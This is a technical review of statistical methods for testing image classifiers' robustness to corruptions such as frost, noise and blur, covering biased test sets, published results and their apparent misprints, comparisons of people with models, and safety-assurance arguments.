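Requirements for safety equipment are often far stricter than a margin of one or two percentage points. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites an international standard under which the most critical parts that operate only on demand may fail at most once in 10,000 uses. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier's error rate is that low, a tester would need it to label about 30,000 independent images without an error.

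### When the images are not a random sample

All of these calculations assume that the test images are a random sample of the images the classifier will receive. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that this is rarely true. Dataset makers usually choose a list of classes, decide how many images they want of each, and fill these quotas from search engines or with their own cameras. Survey researchers call this quota sampling and have found that it can give quite different results from a good random sample. Goldman and Tsotsos's evidence from computer vision includes classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that did much worse on new test sets collected by the same process as the originals.

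They support the argument with a formula for the expected squared error of an accuracy estimate. For N test images from a population of M, it is

E[ρ²] × ((M − 1)/N) × (1 − N/M) × σ²,

where σ² is the variance of correctness and ρ is the correlation, over the whole population, between an image being in the test set and the classifier getting it right. If a tester collected half of all possible images but ρ was 0.1, the estimate would be no better than one from a random sample of 100 images. Since nobody can calculate ρ from the test set alone, the only general limit on the error is σ², and this limit does not shrink as N grows.

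Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that a tester might need half of the population to get within 5 points of the true accuracy. They assume that the correlation ρ stays at 0.1, which is impossible for a small sample. Under their limit on ρ, 2,000 images from a population of 10²⁰ cannot have a ρ above about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Even so, in a population that large, a ρ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ is enough for a typical error of 3 points. The limit of σ² is also a worst case, so it isn't evidence that the bias in any particular test set is large.

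A simple example shows why more images do not help. Suppose a car's camera takes 90% of its pictures in daylight and 10% at night, and that frost costs the classifier 0.5 points of accuracy by day and 8 points by night. The true loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.25 points, so the classifier should fail at a margin of 1 point. If the test set contains only daylight pictures and 5% of pairs are discordant, the chances of a pass are:

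| Daylight images | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26% |
| 20,000 | 94% |
| 200,000 | almost 100% |

With a representative sample, the chance of a wrong verdict would be below 5% at every size. The larger daylight sets make the wrong verdict more likely because they give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Bootstrap runs with two different seeds would also both give that wrong verdict.

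If the test set includes some night pictures, the tester can measure the loss separately for day and night and weight each by its share of actual use. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt such corrections because the tester would need reliable figures for the shares and a nearly random choice of images within each group. Weighting also can't help with a kind of image that the test set lacks. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend judging models by how they reach their decisions instead of by accuracy, but this would not produce a failure rate to compare with a margin.

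Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random sampling is possible for a narrowly defined source. For example, a tester could collect every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, these images can serve as a random sample of what it will produce later. Applying the result to nearby hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

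A robustness test can therefore support a claim about a stated source of images. Hu and colleagues likewise limit their human thresholds to images that share characteristics such as resolution and the objects they show. Their example is road scenes from one area, taken by cameras of the same resolution and quality. A carmaker could store every frame from its test cars in one city, draw 2,000 at random and apply the paired bound to that archive. The random draw makes the bound valid for the archive even if many frames come from the same journeys. How well the test supports a claim about future journeys in that city depends on how many separate journeys the archive contains.

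Resampling cannot extend the result to another city. Knopov and Shvai argue that, for benchmarks, neither resampling nor new images from the same source can account for the choice of source. They see two remedies, which are to model explicitly how benchmarks arise or to test on several of them. For the carmaker, the second would mean building archives in several cities and reporting the loss for each.

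## What the tests have found in published classifiers

In 2022, Hu and colleagues tried their procedure on 13 classifiers that other researchers had trained and released, seven for CIFAR-10 images and six for ImageNet photographs. (Their results include 14, because one ImageNet network appears only under Gaussian noise and another replaces it for the other transformations.) They counted every answer as either "car" or "not car". They tested the CIFAR-10 classifiers on frost, JPEG compression, and changes in contrast and brightness, and the ImageNet classifiers on Gaussian noise, frost, defocus blur, and changes in brightness.

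No classifier passed either requirement under any transformation. Accuracy fell in all 52 pairings of a classifier with a transformation. Agreement loss was slightly negative in seven of the 24 ImageNet pairings, which Hu and colleagues took as a sign that those classifiers were close to passing. Failures were likely because the rule permits no loss and adds an allowance for error. The sizes of the losses are therefore more informative than whether a classifier passed.

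These are the results for two ImageNet classifiers under Gaussian noise and all seven CIFAR-10 classifiers under JPEG compression. Benchmark accuracy is how accurately a classifier spots cars in the matching part of ImageNet-C, or of CIFAR-10-C for the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Classifier | Benchmark accuracy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy loss (points) | Agreement loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
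| **Gaussian noise, ImageNet** | | | | | |
| resnext101_a+d | 99.62% | 99.70% | 99.59% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| ResNet50 | 99.24% | 99.53% | 99.08% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| **JPEG compression, CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| RLAT | 99.10% | 99.27% | 94.43% | 4.84 | 2.17 (doubtful) |
| RLATAugMixNoJSD | 98.99% | 99.42% | 96.59% | 2.83 | 6.25 (doubtful) |
| Gauss50percent | 98.97% | 99.15% | 97.01% | 2.14 | 2.55 |
| Augmix_ResNeXt | 98.94% | 99.49% | 95.16% | 4.33 | 4.61 |
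| Augmix_WRN | 98.86% | 99.42% | 95.11% | 4.31 | 4.43 |
| AugMixNoJSD | 98.68% | 99.53% | 94.43% | 5.10 | 5.09 |
| Standard | 97.34% | 99.52% | 93.59% | 5.93 | 5.95 |

Across all transformations, accuracy losses ranged from 0.11 to 0.53 points on ImageNet and from 0.84 to 8.03 points on CIFAR-10. No model passed, but with a margin of one point and paired standard errors, all 24 ImageNet pairings would meet the accuracy requirement, while at most one of the 28 CIFAR-10 pairings would.

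### Rank changes larger than the noise

Hu and colleagues also ranked the classifiers by benchmark accuracy, by accuracy loss and by agreement loss. When a classifier ranked lower in their test than on the benchmark, they called this a reliability gap that the benchmark had missed.

Some networks change rank only because the benchmark ranking uses accuracy on altered images, while the new ranking uses the drop in accuracy. On ImageNet, resnext101_a+d was more accurate than a network listed as aug+deep both before and after the brightness change, but it ranked second to aug+deep on accuracy loss because it started from a higher accuracy.

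Chance explains most of the others. Suppose each result comes from 10,000 pairs, as in the paper's worked example, with separate draws for each classifier. The paired standard error of an accuracy loss is then roughly 0.05 to 0.1 points on ImageNet and 0.1 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. In 23 cases, two classifiers swap order between the benchmark ranking and the ranking by accuracy loss. In 18 of these, including all seven on ImageNet, their losses differ by less than two standard errors of the difference.

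Four of the remaining five swaps involve RLAT. Under frost, RLAT ranked fifth on the benchmark, ahead of Gauss50percent and Standard, but lost the most accuracy, 5.34 points. Standard lost 3.89 points, a difference of 1.45 with a standard error of about 0.3. Under JPEG compression, RLAT ranked first on the benchmark but lost far more accuracy than Gauss50percent or RLATAugMixNoJSD. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so the draws included many of them more than once. This could raise the standard errors by at most 40%, and the differences in accuracy loss behind all four swaps would still exceed two standard errors.

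This gap is therefore real, and Hu and colleagues' explanation is plausible. The changes in the benchmark images tend to be mild, and for JPEG compression they cover less than the range that people tolerate. RLAT's exact rank under JPEG compression is less certain, because the classifiers ranked third, fourth and sixth on accuracy loss are all within 0.6 points of it.

The rankings by agreement loss are much less reliable, because the baseline contains only 500 pairs. At 99.6% agreement, the standard error of the baseline estimate is 0.28 percentage points. Under Gaussian noise, the agreement losses of all six ImageNet classifiers lie between −0.02 and 0.11 points. Changing one label in the baseline would move a loss by 0.2 points, which is more than the gap between the largest and smallest of these losses.

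One of the reported gaps depends on a single label of this kind. Hu and colleagues call the predictions of resnext101_a+d inconsistent because it ranks fifth on agreement loss under noise. Yet it kept 99.70% of its labels over the whole tolerated range, the highest share of the six. It ranks fifth because only one label changed among its 500 baseline pairs, while two changed for each of the others. If a second label had changed, its agreement loss would have been −0.10 points and it would have ranked first.

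Frost produced a similar result on ImageNet. ResNet50 kept 99.11% of its labels and aug+deep kept 99.42%, but ResNet50 ranked higher on agreement loss because its baseline was worse. Ranking by agreement over the tolerated range would avoid this problem because all 10,000 pairs contribute and the standard error is below 0.1 points on ImageNet. Apart from three doubtful entries, no change of rank in agreement loss exceeds two standard errors.

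### Entries that look misprinted

The most obvious misprint is in the results for defocus blur, where the accuracy loss of the classifier ANT_SIN appears as 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points. Its accuracies of 99.70% and 99.17% differ by 0.53 points, so the entry should be 0.0053. ANT_SIN ranks last of the six with either value.

ANT_SIN's agreement figures for brightness are probably in the wrong order. Its baseline, the agreement on the least-changed pairs, is listed as 99.3%, and its agreement over the whole range as 99.8%. This gives a loss of −0.5 points, the most favourable in the table. But of the 24 ImageNet baselines, only this one is not a multiple of 0.2 points, and swapping the two figures would remove the exception. ANT_SIN's loss would then be +0.5 points, and it would drop from first place to fifth.

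The other two doubtful entries are the agreement figures for RLAT and RLATAugMixNoJSD under JPEG compression, which do not fit their accuracies. The paper's text ranks RLAT last for every transformation, including JPEG compression, but the table ranks it fifth on accuracy loss and first on agreement loss. If the two agreement figures were swapped, RLAT would be last on agreement loss, as in the text. RLATAugMixNoJSD would be first instead of last, which would remove the inconsistency that Hu and colleagues report for it. The swap is only a guess, because RLATAugMixNoJSD would still have fewer changed labels (2.27%) than its fall in accuracy requires (2.83%).

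### Missed cars, false alarms and object detection

The accuracies near 100% are also hard to interpret. About ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of car. If the program drew evenly from the ImageNet validation set, only about 1% of the photographs showed a car, and a classifier that always answered "not car" would have been right about 99% of the time. ResNet50 scored 99.08% under noise, a loss of 0.45 points. If all the additional errors were missed cars, noise made it miss nearly half of the cars, but if they were all false alarms, it missed no more cars than it did without noise.

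Hu and colleagues attribute the high accuracies to the task having only two labels, but do not give the share of cars in these tests. That share matters because a classifier can score well by always choosing the more common label. In CIFAR-10, one of the ten classes is cars, so always answering "not car" would score 90%, close to RLAT's 91.33% under changes in contrast. For a car's camera, testers should report missed cars and false alarms separately.

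The 2023 extension, *Decompovision*, divides the test by task. It treats object detection as two steps, finding where an object is and then naming it, and uses the rule

precision of detection = precision of finding × precision of naming what was found.

Overall precision is the product of precision in finding objects and precision in naming them. If neither falls when the image changes, overall precision cannot fall, so a detector that meets both smaller requirements also meets the overall one. But a detector can meet the overall requirement even though it has become worse at finding objects. For example, if precision in finding drops from 0.90 to 0.85 and precision in naming rises from 0.80 to 0.85, overall precision rises from 0.720 to 0.723. Testing both steps needs no correction for multiple tests, because the detector must pass both.

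Hu, Marsso and colleagues compared how well two detectors find people in photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection. Both had an average precision of 0.39, a summary score that combines precision and recall. On a 0-to-1 scale of how far a detector meets a requirement, the first scored 0.77 for finding and 0.84 for naming, while the second scored 0.81 for finding and 0.73 for naming. The second may suit a system that only needs to know that something is there, though the presentation gives no error estimates for these scores.

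Instance segmentation, which also traces each object's outline, adds a third factor to the product. The tests of finding and naming objects can be reused for it. In one example, testing segmentation took about 180 seconds after the detection tests, compared with 692 seconds on its own. Reusing the human results in the same way can cut the time for those experiments by a third.

### People and models over the whole scale

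Shen and colleagues compared classifiers directly with people. Their 7,718 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, giving about 70,000 answers on altered images and 50,000 on originals. The 14 corruptions included several kinds of noise and blur, frost, and changes in brightness and colour. By their count, the researchers tested 21 models, including newer designs such as the vision transformer DINOv2.

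From their fitted curves of accuracy and agreement against visual change, Shen and colleagues calculated two indices that compare each model with people:

- the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is 1 minus the area by which people lead the model, divided by the area under the human curve;
- the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is the area by which the model leads people, divided by the area under the model's curve.

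An HMRI of 1 means the model does at least as well as people at every level of change. A model can have an HMRI below 1 and an MRSI above zero if it does better than people at some levels and worse at others.

Under Gaussian noise, no model reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The vision transformers DINOv2 and DeiT-B and a ConvNeXt convolutional network came closest. They beat people only where visual change exceeded about 0.85, when the noise had hidden most of what people use to recognise an object. The gaps between models and people were largest for blur.

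The same three models did reach an HMRI of 1 for agreement under Gaussian noise, but the comparison favours them. As in the 2022 experiment, agreement is measured between different people but between a single model's own answers. This helps to explain why every model scored higher than people on agreement when the noise was slight.

Shen and colleagues also tested the 2022 paper's untested hypothesis that training on a wider range of changes helps, by retraining an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 12,000 altered images. The table gives average accuracies. Those for people were calculated from the published areas and indices, using human average = model average × (1 − MRSI) / HMRI.

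| Corruption | People | ResNet-50 before retraining | ResNet-50 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84% | 53.2% | 69.4% |
| Frost | 81% | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| Glass blur | 82% | 46.8% | 64.7% |

Retraining closed about two-fifths to half of each gap. These averages cover the whole scale, including changes that people cannot tolerate, so they are not accuracies within the tolerated range of the 2022 test.

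Human accuracy fell in much the same way under four kinds of noise, including Gaussian and uniform noise, which differ only in how the random values are distributed. Most models came closer to people under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise. The choice of which noise to test therefore matters, because a result for one kind may not hold for another that looks the same to a person.

The study uses 83% confidence intervals to compare the human curves with one another. It reports no confidence bounds for the indices of individual models, so small differences between models are hard to judge.

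### Newer models and new distortions

By 2025, many models had been trained on billions of web images, including plenty of blurred and compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show familiarity with its corruptions instead of an ability to handle new ones. They made six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 vision models plus the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, showing them each image for 2.5 seconds.

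| | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| Best model (EVA-G) | 67.5% |
| Best person on each distortion | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

The best models now score higher than people on these distortions, where people used to lead. If anything, the comparison with the best people favors the human side. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% combines the top scores of different people, and picking top scores from small samples tends to exaggerate them. People still led on the tile mosaics, where the best person scored 58.0% and the best model 53.6%.

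The researchers plotted 95% confidence intervals for the accuracy of the best model and the best person at each intensity. They made the dataset large enough for a 3-point difference between models to be statistically significant. Each distortion has 4,368 images at each of five intensities, so at 50% accuracy a model's interval is about ±1.5 points. A participant saw only about 60 images at each intensity of a distortion, so the corresponding interval is about ±13 points. Each interval describes a single accuracy, so a one-sided bound on accuracy loss would also require the number of discordant pairs.

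A model with a higher average accuracy can still miss images that people recognise. Li and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of models and people overlap, using a score that is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for complete overlap. The scores were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45. If a person and a model are each right on 60% of images, they would both be right or both be wrong on 52% of images by chance, and on about 66% with a score of 0.3. The model would therefore still miss many images that the person gets right, which the principle "if a human can see it, so should your system" is meant to prevent. The researchers suspect that some models use the background visible between the stickers, a cue that may fail elsewhere.

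Ordinary corruptions still affect some widely used models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of CLIP and DINOv2 under nine changes, including JPEG compression, frost and blur. These models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify it. For each image, the study measured how far the embedding moved as the setting of each change varied, for example by finding the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the altered versions. Finding this ball requires no labels, and its size, unlike an average, does not depend on how often mild and severe changes occur.

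Liu and colleagues found that the models were generally not robust, though vision transformers did better than ResNets of similar size. Glass blur lowered the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Average accuracy on the altered images fell roughly in a straight line as the embeddings spread out, so an operator could use the spread to decide which images to label first.

When models answer questions about images, many benchmark questions get the same answer however badly the image is damaged. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) selects questions whose answers are sensitive to corruption and uses them to compare 13 models under 19 corruptions at five severities. Selecting questions this way distinguishes models more efficiently but no longer estimates the average loss over the whole benchmark. In the example with 2,000 images, keeping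 the 120 pairs whose label changed and only 380 others would raise the measured loss from 1 point to 4.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions on which accuracy on clean images was only weakly related to robustness. It also cites a study of 84 CLIP models that found the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

The gap between people and the best models has thus closed on LAION-C's distortions. Shen and colleagues found the largest gap for blur, but none of these studies repeats their comparison with people on newer models, so the studies do not settle whether that gap has closed. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

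### Results in a safety argument

A developer who wants to use such results has to fit them into a safety argument, a structured case with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a process for building such an argument for a machine-learning component. In *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025) consider AMLAS insufficient for changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light. They propose a more general definition of reliability and an extension, AMLAS-r, that adds arguments about reliability before deployment.

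*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* says that performance should remain "reasonably unaffected" by such changes. That wording allows a margin above zero, which the 2022 rule does not. But if only one photograph in a hundred shows a car, a classifier could miss every car and stay within a one-point margin, so the argument would also need a limit on missed cars.
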